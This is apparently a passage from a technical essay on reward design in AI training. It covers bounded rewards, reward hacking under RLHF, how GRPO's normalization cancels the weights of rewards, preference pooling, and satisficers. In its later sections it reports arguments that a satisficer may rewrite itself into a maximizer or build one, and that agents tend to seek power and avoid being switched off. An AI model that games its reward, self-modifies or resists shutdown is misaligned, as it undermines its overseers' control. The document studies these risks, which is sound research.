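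Light-tailed errors in a reward model can still make optimization backfire if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose a reward model judges excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. Almost all of the highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the model overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that too much optimization against a reward model lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models that looked light-tailed, and they suggest that dependence of this general kind explains the drop in quality.

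### What a bound changes

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart because no rare answer can have an enormous score. On a 0-to-1 scale, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.0003, as in the last row of the table, the average can rise by at most about 0.012, compared with 10 or more without a bound.

The bound has to apply to each answer's score before the scores are averaged. Kwa and colleagues consider a designer who instead applies a bounded function to the average score. Rare, enormous errors can still raise that average as high as needed with almost no drift from the starting model, so the best policies have about the same true quality as that model. This is the same mistake as bounding the archive agent's totals after adding up the hypotheses.

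Holding the amount of drift fixed doesn't reliably help either. Kwa and colleagues consider a model that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the exploits are. Once the average score is large, the model raises it further by making the exploits more extreme, and reduces drift by letting quality fall. They think true quality would probably end up no better than at the start.

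They add that a bound can misrepresent what people want. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

How much a bound restrains training also depends on β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. If rewards run from 0 to B, the ideal solution makes no answer more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model, so the KL divergence is at most B/β. Wang and colleagues prove a limit of the same form. With B = 1 and β = 1, an answer can become at most 2.7 times as likely. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which raises the limit to e^200 for the same B, so almost any answer the starting model might conceivably give could become common.

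Another remedy is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. One version takes the logarithm of the average increase, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithms. That version gives 18.4 instead of 0.0003 in the last row of the table. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in average score for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

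They also tested the idea on a small language model. Their reward model's scores looked light-tailed, so they made them heavy-tailed by raising each score's absolute value to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 2 becomes 256, but the ranking of answers doesn't change. Under a KL penalty, the reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave steadier results. The experiment shows that changing only the sizes of rewards can ruin training, but not that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails.

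*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. This worked better than a KL penalty across several experiments.

### Two bounded schemes, two results

Fu and colleagues compared several ways to reshape a reward model's scores. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma2-2B, and trained it with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model agreed with the human choice in about 70% of test pairs. After one pass through the data, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. In the table, r is the raw score, and μ and s are its running mean and standard deviation. The win rates are adjusted for judges' preference for long answers.

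| Reward in training | Formula | Win rate | Length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Standardized | (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clipped | r, limited to between μ − s and μ + s | 0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | ln σ(r − r₈₅) | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Min-max | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Centred sigmoid | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the last row, r_ref is the score of a reference answer, which the starting model gives to the same prompt. The reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer would beat a reference answer, averaged over ten reference answers. Using only one worked about as well. Fu and colleagues call this method Preference as Reward.

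Clipping and min-max scaling both limit the reward at any given moment, but the model trained with clipping lost every comparison, while the one trained with min-max scaling won two thirds. Fu and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but the formulas suggest that clipping failed because its limits move with the running mean. When the model finds a way to raise its scores, the upper limit rises too. Clipping therefore keeps any one answer from scoring far above recent answers, but it doesn't limit how much scores can rise overall.

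For example, suppose the starting model's scores average 0, and the average rises to 5 and then 20. The standard deviation stays at 1, the lowest score seen is −3, and the highest is 3 above the current average.

| Average raw score | Clipping range | Gain from 1 more point, clipped | Gain, min-max | Gain, centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
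| 20 | 19 to 21 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.000000001 |

Under clipping, another point is worth as much at 20 as it was at 0. Under min-max scaling, each new record widens the range and makes further points worth less compared with the drift penalty. The sigmoid measures every answer against the starting model, which doesn't change, so there is soon almost nothing left to gain. (PPO's own rescaling of advantages complicates the comparison, because it can partly undo a change of units.)

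Two other results fit this explanation. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rate fell under min-max scaling but stayed high under the centred sigmoid. In a separate test with fixed ceilings, a lower ceiling reduced the raw score but raised the win rate. The log-sigmoid measures scores against r₈₅, the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. It has an upper bound but no lower bound, and its result fell in between.

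Saturation is useful here, although it let an unlikely guess about what its overseers wanted determine the archive agent's behaviour when sorting was nearly finished. Once the sigmoid is almost flat, the drift penalty is the main remaining influence, and it pulls the model back towards ordinary answers.

A fixed cap on rewards can also be too low. Wang and colleagues tested a hard cap in systems that use rewards to steer a model while it writes, without retraining it. In one system, the average reward was 2.95 for the original model, 3.10 with unshaped rewards and only 2.96 with capped ones, because the cap had removed the distinctions between acceptable and excellent answers. A smooth threshold, set separately for each prompt, raised the average to 3.37. Min-max scaling gave uneven results, which they attribute to outliers squeezing the other scores together, as the doomsday option did in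 the trolley problem.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses ways of selecting answers when every reward lies between 0 and 1. Even when the ends of the scale are well chosen, the relationship between an answer's true quality and its chance of being selected depends on how many answers score near the top, where the reward model's errors do the most harm.

Fu and colleagues repeated their main comparison with other models and a second dataset. With PPO, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero on unshaped rewards but held up with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base did well with or without the sigmoid. The sigmoid's effect was smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that rescales rewards within groups of answers. To check the automated judges, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers by hand. One preferred the sigmoid-trained model in 70% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the automated judge's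 68.5%.

They believe that the bound helps mainly by making the critic's predictions more stable, which would explain the smaller effect with GRPO, since it has no critic. They also prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. But with their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, so the theorem alone doesn't explain much of the improvement. They report that the sigmoid hardly raises the best win rate a model reaches during training. It mainly keeps the model near that peak for longer, which gives engineers more time to stop training.

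### Counting wins instead of strength

Reward models usually learn from many people's pooled comparisons, without a record of who made which. This imposes a bounded scale on each person, even if nobody designs one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats another answer.

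The Borda count uses how each person ranks the answers and ignores how strong their preferences are. An answer's score is the share of all answers it beats in a person's ranking, averaged over everyone. Each person's share is between 0 and 1, so a group that provides a fraction p of the comparisons can shift the difference between two answers' scores by at most p, however much it cares. The same limit applies to a preference hypothesis with credence p, although here p is the fraction of comparisons the group supplied rather than the probability that its view is right.

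Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For a minority, this information may determine whether they can go at all. To put numbers on it, suppose 80% of users are high-income and the chatbot can discuss one of three subjects:

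| | Pell Grants | Essay tips | Campus tours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to high-income users (80%) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value to low-income users (20%) | 100 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Average value** | **20.6** | **1** | **0.9** |
| Share of comparisons won, high-income | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of comparisons won, low-income | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average share won** | **0.2** | **0.9** | **0.4** |

Pell Grants have by far the highest average value but win the fewest comparisons. They would win no more if their value to low-income students rose from 100 to a million, because a comparison records only which answer won. The majority's mild preference for essay tips therefore counts as much as a strong one would.

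The result also depends on which alternatives people compare. With only Pell Grants and essay tips on the list, the grants would win if more than half of users were low-income. Adding campus tours raises the threshold to two thirds, because low-income users now help essay tips by ranking them above tours.

This gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60% of users are low-income. If everyone answers honestly, essay tips win 0.7 of their comparisons and Pell Grants 0.6. If the low-income users pretend to like essay tips least, the share for essay tips falls to 0.4, and Pell Grants come first.

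Pooling can still reflect how strongly people feel. If people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by average value. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because users disagree far more about the grants than about the other subjects. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. They don't conclude that strong preferences should always prevail, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

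### Errors in one reward model and rival hypotheses

The experiments on clipping and sigmoids test whether a bound protects training from errors in a single reward model. They don't test an agent that holds several explicit hypotheses about what its overseers want and gives one of them a tiny credence. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, an extremely high score was usually a mistake, so ignoring it did little harm. But an unlikely hypothesis about preferences may be true, and then a bound can make the agent give too little weight to real stakes. To measure both the protection and the harm, researchers would have to train agents on rival reward models with known credences and real differences in stakes, and then vary which model is correct.

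*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes earlier work that combined the scores of several reward models and found that cautious combinations reduced reward hacking. Fu and colleagues tested a related method, which averages the internal weights of five reward models and had a win rate of 60.7%. But those five models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their learning rates and random seeds. Their disagreements come from these training differences, so the models are a poor substitute for different views of what people want.

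Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons were based on which answer was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness data, 3.7% on the harmlessness data and 25.1% on both.

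They then trained a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. The rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both. The disagreement was between two real standards, but each supplied half of the data, so neither resembled a hypothesis with credence 0.001. The test also covered only the reward model's rankings, not the behaviour of a language model trained on them.

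Cautious combination would also change how much protection a bounded scale gives. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a formula for training with a KL penalty when the reward is uncertain. In its cautious form, the effective reward is

−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the possible rewards. In the archive, with both hypotheses on a 0-to-1 scale and β = 1, deleting scores 0.998 and asking 0.900, so the agent deletes the files. With β = 0.1, deleting scores only 0.686 and asking still scores 0.900, so the agent asks. The unlikely hypothesis has credence 0.001 in both cases, but with the smaller β it lowers the score for deleting by about 0.31. The limit on its influence therefore requires an ordinary weighted average as well as a bounded scale.

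## How rescaling inside training can cancel a bound

A designer can bound every reward and still lose the bound during training, because some algorithms rescale rewards before they update the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, works in five steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. G is often eight.
2. A program or a reward model scores each answer.
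3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage.
5. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

GRPO needs no critic because it uses the group's mean score as the baseline. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the mean is uncontroversial. The division is disputed because it changes the objective.

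| Scores in a group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 0s and four 1s | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| Four 1.000s and four 1.001s | 1.0005 | 0.0005 | −1 and +1 |

Adding a constant to every score changes only the mean. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the gaps and the standard deviation by the same factor. Neither change affects the advantages, so using them to squeeze all rewards into the range from 0 to 1 does not limit the advantages. In a group of size G, the advantages cannot exceed √(G − 1), or about 2.6 for a group of eight, but this limit stays the same however small the differences in reward are.

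Suppose the total reward is 0.999 times a main score plus 0.001 times a minor one, and both scores lie between 0 and 1. If half of the eight answers succeed on the main score, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the minor score can add only about 0.002 to the gap between two answers' advantages. If all eight tie on the main score and split evenly on the minor one, the minor score alone creates a gap of 2, and it would do so even if its weight were one in a million.

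The division changes how strongly each group influences the model relative to other groups, but never which answer in a group scores higher. An agent making a single choice could use a minor score to break a tie without losing anything on the main score. But a training update changes parameters the model uses for every prompt, so what the model learns from tied groups can affect its behaviour elsewhere.

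Bay and Yearick calculate from measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight attempts would tie, with all eight right or all eight wrong. Suppose a minor score with weight 0.001 split all of the tied groups evenly, and the main score split the rest evenly. The minor score would then supply 44% of the total push with the division and less than 0.1% without it.

The division also weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the penalty limits the shift in odds between two answers to about 0.1% when their rewards differ by 0.001, but to a factor of e², or about 7, when they differ by 2.

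The variance normalization that philosophers propose for moral theories rescales each theory's values before adding them up, so a theory's credence still limits its influence. GRPO rescales the total, so the weights can cancel.

### The dark room

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested how much damage this can do. The main experiments used Qwen3 language models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text commands. The model earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted features of its next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These rewards largely cancel when summed, so over a run they could add at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

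Each group contained four runs of up to 50 steps. The software pooled the steps and calculated the mean and standard deviation over as many as 200 values. When all four runs failed, the rewards differed only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. In these groups the advantages reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

The model therefore learned to stay where its observations were easy to predict. It then failed more tasks, so the prediction reward was decisive in more groups. By the end, it predicted perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

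Reducing the prediction reward's coefficient didn't help. In a group where every run fails, the coefficient multiplies both the gaps and the standard deviation they are divided by, so it cancels. Wang tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached 7 to 9 each time, with no trend, and the success rate ended at 1% or lower. The coefficient would stop cancelling only if it were so small that the penalty for invalid actions, or the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, outweighed the prediction reward.

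Wang then evaluated the models with 4 billion parameters on 140 games:

| Training method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, skipping groups where every run failed | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately | 27.9% |

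The runs that scored 0.7% and 52.9% differed only in whether they used the division. The prediction reward brought no measurable benefit even without the division, so the higher score came from removing it. Removing the division prevented collapse, but when Wang removed it 70 steps after a model had collapsed, the model didn't recover.

Rescaling can cancel a bound even without exact ties. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial scores, training with the prediction reward ended at 1.0% success, compared with 60.4% without it. Removing the division brought the rate back to 59.4%.

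In another test, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random values of the same variance. Success in ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO on the same measure, but the model didn't collapse completely. So amplified noise was harmful by itself, but the complete collapses occurred with a reward that the model could control. All these results come from one family of models, and Wang ran most of the variants only once.

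A minor reward that dominates training can also be useful. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained models only on mathematics problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts, and added a second reward to distinguish between the correct answers. With a reward model's score as the second reward, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 40.2 across eight benchmarks, compared with 38.7 for ordinary GRPO. With a reward for varied answers, it averaged 35.1, slightly below its 35.8 before training.

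### When the differences are noise

A single reward can cause the same trouble if it contains errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as true quality plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group of answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the variance in scores. In a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.1, it makes up half. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives both groups advantages of the same overall size, so the second group affects the model as much as the first, even though half the variance in its scores is noise.

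*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the spread of rewards falls to a tenth and the noise stays the same, the minimum error becomes a hundred times larger.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with a reward model as the judge. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from another test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. On mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

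Rewards of 0 and 1 limit the amplification because their standard deviation can't be tiny unless it is zero. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in eight is right, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages about threefold. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the division had little effect in short training runs on school mathematics. Four variants of GRPO, including one without the division, ended with average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%.

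Amplification may also help explain why Fu and colleagues' sigmoid rewards made less difference with GRPO than with PPO. Answers that score 5 and 6 points above the reference answer get sigmoid rewards of 0.993 and 0.998, and GRPO can turn that small gap into a large one when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### One vote in forty

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to rival guesses about what people want. They trained language models to recommend films, books and music in response to requests on Reddit. Several people usually reply to a request, and they rarely name the same titles.

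One way to combine the replies is to reward a title by the share of people who named it. This treats each person as a preference hypothesis, with equal credence in each. With 40 people, a title that one of them named earns 1/40, and a title that all of them named earns 1. But the algorithm compares eight lists position by position and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards at each position. If only one list has a rewarded title at some position, its advantage there is about 2.6 whether one person or all 40 named the title, so the division cancels the 40-fold difference in reward.

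In one run with this reward, the KL divergence from the starting model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally with a control on list length, so the 40-fold amplification is a worst case. The researchers' preferred method gives a reward of 1 to every title that anyone named. This avoids tiny differences, but it counts one person's suggestion as much as a unanimous one.

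### Large stakes shrink too

The division can also hide a large loss. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when there are two answers per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two answers' rewards.

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 archives, with a group of two attempts at each. One attempt deletes the old files and the other asks first. In 999 archives the files are clutter, so deleting earns 1 and asking earns 0.9. In the other archive they are irreplaceable, so deleting earns −1,000,000 and asking earns 0. After the division, training pushes towards deleting 999 times and towards asking once, with equal force each time. The agent learns to delete even though the reward has no lower bound.

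The result reverses if the designer averages the two hypotheses before training. Deleting then scores about −999 in every archive and asking scores about 0.9, so asking ranks higher in every group. A rare, huge loss keeps its effect on the ranking only if it is averaged in before the division.

Without the division, the size of rewards still affects training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models that could either give an unverifiable verdict for a guaranteed reward b or attempt a verifiable one, which earned r if it succeeded. They compared b with p × r, where p was the success rate before training. When p × r was greater than b, no run ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. They state that the usual division would move this threshold. In groups of two, for example, the attempt would earn more than the unverifiable verdict with probability p, for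 any r greater than b.

### What each fix limits

Several changes to GRPO restore a limit on a minor reward. In the table, w is the minor reward's weight, and the main and minor scores both lie between 0 and 1. The limits follow from the formulas, not from experiments.

| Method | Most the minor reward can add to the gap between two advantages | With w = 0.001 and eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | √(2G), whatever the weight | 4 |
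| No division | w | 0.001 |
| Separate normalization | w√(2G), before any further rescaling | 0.004 |
| Minimum denominator c | w/c | 0.01 if c = 0.1 |
| Skipping groups that tie on the main score | wG/√(G − 1), approximately, if the main score is 0 or 1 | 0.003 |

For comparison, a main score that splits the group evenly creates a gap of about 1 without the division and about 2 with it.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops the division. This gives the tightest limit and produced the best results in Wang's tests with the prediction reward. But the limit also applies to useful minor rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, the rate was 0%, although tool-use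 accuracy was nearly as high. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the format reward had only a sixth of the correctness reward's range, and there was no division to enlarge it.

GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds them up using their weights. Because the weights are applied after this normalization, they no longer cancel within a group. GDPO produced the correct format 81% of the time. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to graded scores for image captions and found that it worked better than ordinary GRPO. Separate normalization can still enlarge noise within a graded reward, but the weight limits how much that reward contributes to the total.

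GDPO then rescales the sum across the whole training batch. If the main reward were tied within every group in the batch, this step would bring the minor reward back to full size and undo the protection. Such ties are unlikely in a large, varied batch, but they could happen if engineers trained only on problems the model always solves.

A limited advantage doesn't guarantee limited influence on behaviour. Liu and colleagues rewarded correct mathematics answers and answers under 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). When they cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on a hard test changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under both GRPO and GDPO. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. In Wang's experiments, separate normalization prevented a total collapse, but the model performed well below one trained with ordinary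 GRPO without the prediction reward.

A minimum denominator would keep the division but stop it from using a very small number. With a minimum of 0.1, the scores of 1.000 and 1.001 would produce advantages of only −0.005 and +0.005. The designer would have to choose the minimum in the reward's own units and change it whenever those units changed. Most software already adds a constant to the denominator, such as the 10^-6 in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026), but this only prevents division by zero. That paper's method also caps extreme advantages, but a cap of 5, for example, would not affect a minor reward that produces advantages of −1 and +1.

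Skipping tied groups works only if the algorithm checks the right score. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is exactly zero, so it would keep a group with four scores of 1.000 and four of 1.001. Wang's filter used task success alone and discarded every group in which all runs failed, which prevented the collapse. If the main score is graded, near-ties pass this filter too, and the minor reward's weight does not limit its effect.

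Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With such a method, Wang's model still succeeded 48.4% of the time when trained with the prediction reward, compared with 55.2% without it. This protection holds as long as the main reward varies somewhere in the batch.

All these limits apply to a single update, and small updates in the same direction can add up. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also divides each parameter's update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the main reward stayed tied across all groups for long enough, Adam could in principle enlarge the minor reward's influence even without GRPO's division.

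### From reward terms to hypotheses

These experiments combined reward terms, not explicit hypotheses about what overseers want. The results carry over by analogy if engineers train a model on a credence-weighted sum of several hypotheses' scores and the algorithm divides that sum by its spread within each group of answers. The likely hypotheses must also give the answers in a group almost equal scores, while an unlikely one gives them different scores.

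Suppose eight attempts at sorting an archive all succeed, but four of them also publish a document. A hypothesis with credence 0.001 assigns a higher reward to publishing, while the likely hypothesis scores all eight attempts the same. Rescaling then gives publishing an advantage of +1 and not publishing −1, as if publishing were what the overseers mainly wanted. If the likely hypothesis subtracted 0.002 for publishing, the signs would reverse, and training would discourage publishing just as strongly. A small error in the likely hypothesis can therefore reverse the direction of a full-sized update.

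The analogy fails for an agent that chooses each action by adding up bounded scores and taking the option with the highest total. The agent doesn't divide these totals by their spread, so the limit of p/(1 − p) on the loss under the other hypotheses still holds.

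## Satisficing and quantilizers: limiting the search instead of the scale

A bounded scale limits how much one hypothesis can add to an option's total, but the agent still looks for the option with the highest total. A designer can instead limit that search, for example by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficer takes an option that scores at or above a set threshold.

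In the archive example, with rescaled scores, deleting the files totals 0.999, asking first totals 0.9001 and leaving them totals 0.001. If the threshold is 0.9, both deleting and asking pass, and the definition of satisficing doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. An agent that picks at random between them deletes the files half the time. If the agent takes the first acceptable option it finds, its choice depends on the order of its search. If it takes the acceptable option with the highest score, it is a maximizer again and deletes the files. A rule such as "prefer the option that is easier to reverse" would make the agent ask rather than delete, but then the rule would be protecting the files, not the threshold.

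On a bounded scale, an unlikely hypothesis barely changes an option's total, so it matters only for options very close to the threshold. It matters much more with the original scores, where the option of deleting totals about −999 and the option of asking totals 0.8991. Nothing passes a threshold of 0.9, so the agent needs another rule for when no option passes.

The designer could instead set a threshold for each hypothesis, for example by requiring an option to score at least 0.5 under both. Deleting scores 0 under the hypothesis that the files are irreplaceable, and leaving them scores 0 under the hypothesis that they are clutter, so the agent asks. It would still ask if its credence that the files were irreplaceable were one in a trillion, because an option that fails under any hypothesis on the list is ruled out. If the list included a third hypothesis, that the overseers must never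 be disturbed, asking would fail too and no option would be left.

### Thresholds on averages

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent whose target is an expected nine paperclips. Being 90% sure that it has made ten meets this target, so the agent doesn't keep trying to become more certain the way a maximizer with a bounded score would.

A commenter on the post points out that this definition doesn't protect the agent from Pascal's mugging. A 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, so it meets the target. To avoid this, the agent has to cap the count in each outcome before averaging, as with a bounded scale. If it counts at most nine paperclips per outcome, the gamble scores only 9 × 10^-100 and misses the target.

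But with the cap in place, an expected score of nine requires complete certainty, so the agent goes back to counting endlessly. The designer therefore has to set the threshold a little below the cap. With a cap of 9 and a threshold of 8.9, for example, the agent can stop once it is about 99% sure that it has nine paperclips.

Another commenter suggests giving the agent several things to satisfice, because maximizing one of them could ruin the others. Armstrong replies that several thresholds reduce to one, because the agent can calculate its surplus over each threshold and require the smallest one to be positive on average. This is stricter than meeting each threshold on average. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two goals exceeds its threshold by 1 and which falls short by 0.5. Each goal has an average surplus of 0.25, but the smaller surplus is always −0.5, so the combined rule rejects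 the gamble.

### Turning into a maximizer

Armstrong's main argument is that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers. An agent that maximizes a score gets at least as high an expected score as one that satisfices it. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code can therefore easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer, which may be simpler than carrying out a complicated plan.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten instead. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her target, so before the toss she expects 8.5 on average. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss,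 she will refuse the nine, which raises her expected total to 9 and meets her target.

The example depends on what kind of satisficer Sally is. If she chooses a whole plan in advance, she can plan to refuse the nine paperclips without rewriting anything, but she then behaves just as a maximizer would. If her score stops rising at nine paperclips, both options have an average score of 8.5, so she gains nothing by changing.

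Others objected that an agent that already expects to meet its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong answers that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the threshold, while remaining a satisficer might not. Becoming a maximizer is therefore one of several acceptable options, and whether the agent chooses it again depends on the tie-breaking rule. A satisficer might equally prefer modest requests, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. It could also build a maximizer to do the work without changing its own code, and that maximizer might continue after the satisficer had reached its target.

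Armstrong also considered requiring the agent never to let its expected score fall below the threshold again. The agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, because without new information its expectations would never change.

### Keeping options open

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) examined a different danger, that an agent might avoid being switched off or gather resources because this keeps more outcomes within reach. They asked how many goals would lead an agent with a given decision rule to behave this way.

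Their simplest case comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. A maximizer survives under four of them, since death has the highest utility in only two. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 always survives when death is worth 0. In the other four cases, death and one of the fruits both qualify, so it survives half the time. Over all six cases, it survives two times in three, the same as the maximizer.

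Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if rearranging the utilities among outcomes can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. They prove that if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, the rule favours the larger set under at least n times as many arrangements as it favours the smaller. The result covers maximizers, satisficers and agents that minimize their score.

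A threshold therefore doesn't remove the tendency, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a motive to survive. An agent that ignored its utilities and picked one of the three endings at random would also survive two times in three, because two of them involve surviving. The theorem also gives every arrangement of utilities equal weight, whereas designers choose goals deliberately. Turner and Tadepalli say the result isn't a concern if the agent shares human interests, and doesn't apply if its decision rule can't be retargeted.

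They expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the early Atari agent DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the values of items in other rooms couldn't redirect it. An algorithm that explores the whole level can pursue whichever item is worth most.

### Aiming for a range

An agent can also have a target that it should neither fall short of nor exceed. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that tracks several quantities without trying to maximize any of them. Its instruction, called an aspiration, is a set of acceptable expected totals. For example, an aspiration could be to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most one euro each.

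The agent meets its aspiration by choosing randomly between actions. Suppose it should sort an average of 100 files. One action commits it to sorting at least 120, and another to sorting at most 60. It takes the first with probability 2/3 and then aims for 120. Otherwise it takes the second and aims for 60, so the average is 100. After each step it sets a new feasible target for the situation it has reached. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always fulfils a feasible aspiration if the environment is finite, its probabilities are known, and the agent can't return to an earlier state.

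Many courses of action usually fulfil the same aspiration, so the agent can choose among them with safety in mind. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that resemble a default policy, or that avoid situations from which a malfunctioning agent could make the environment very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing these criteria, since that would bring back the original problem. The agent instead picks at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen.

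They also compare the design with a satisficer. An agent whose aspiration is "at least e" starts out as a satisficer, but its later targets can have upper limits below the highest achievable score, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

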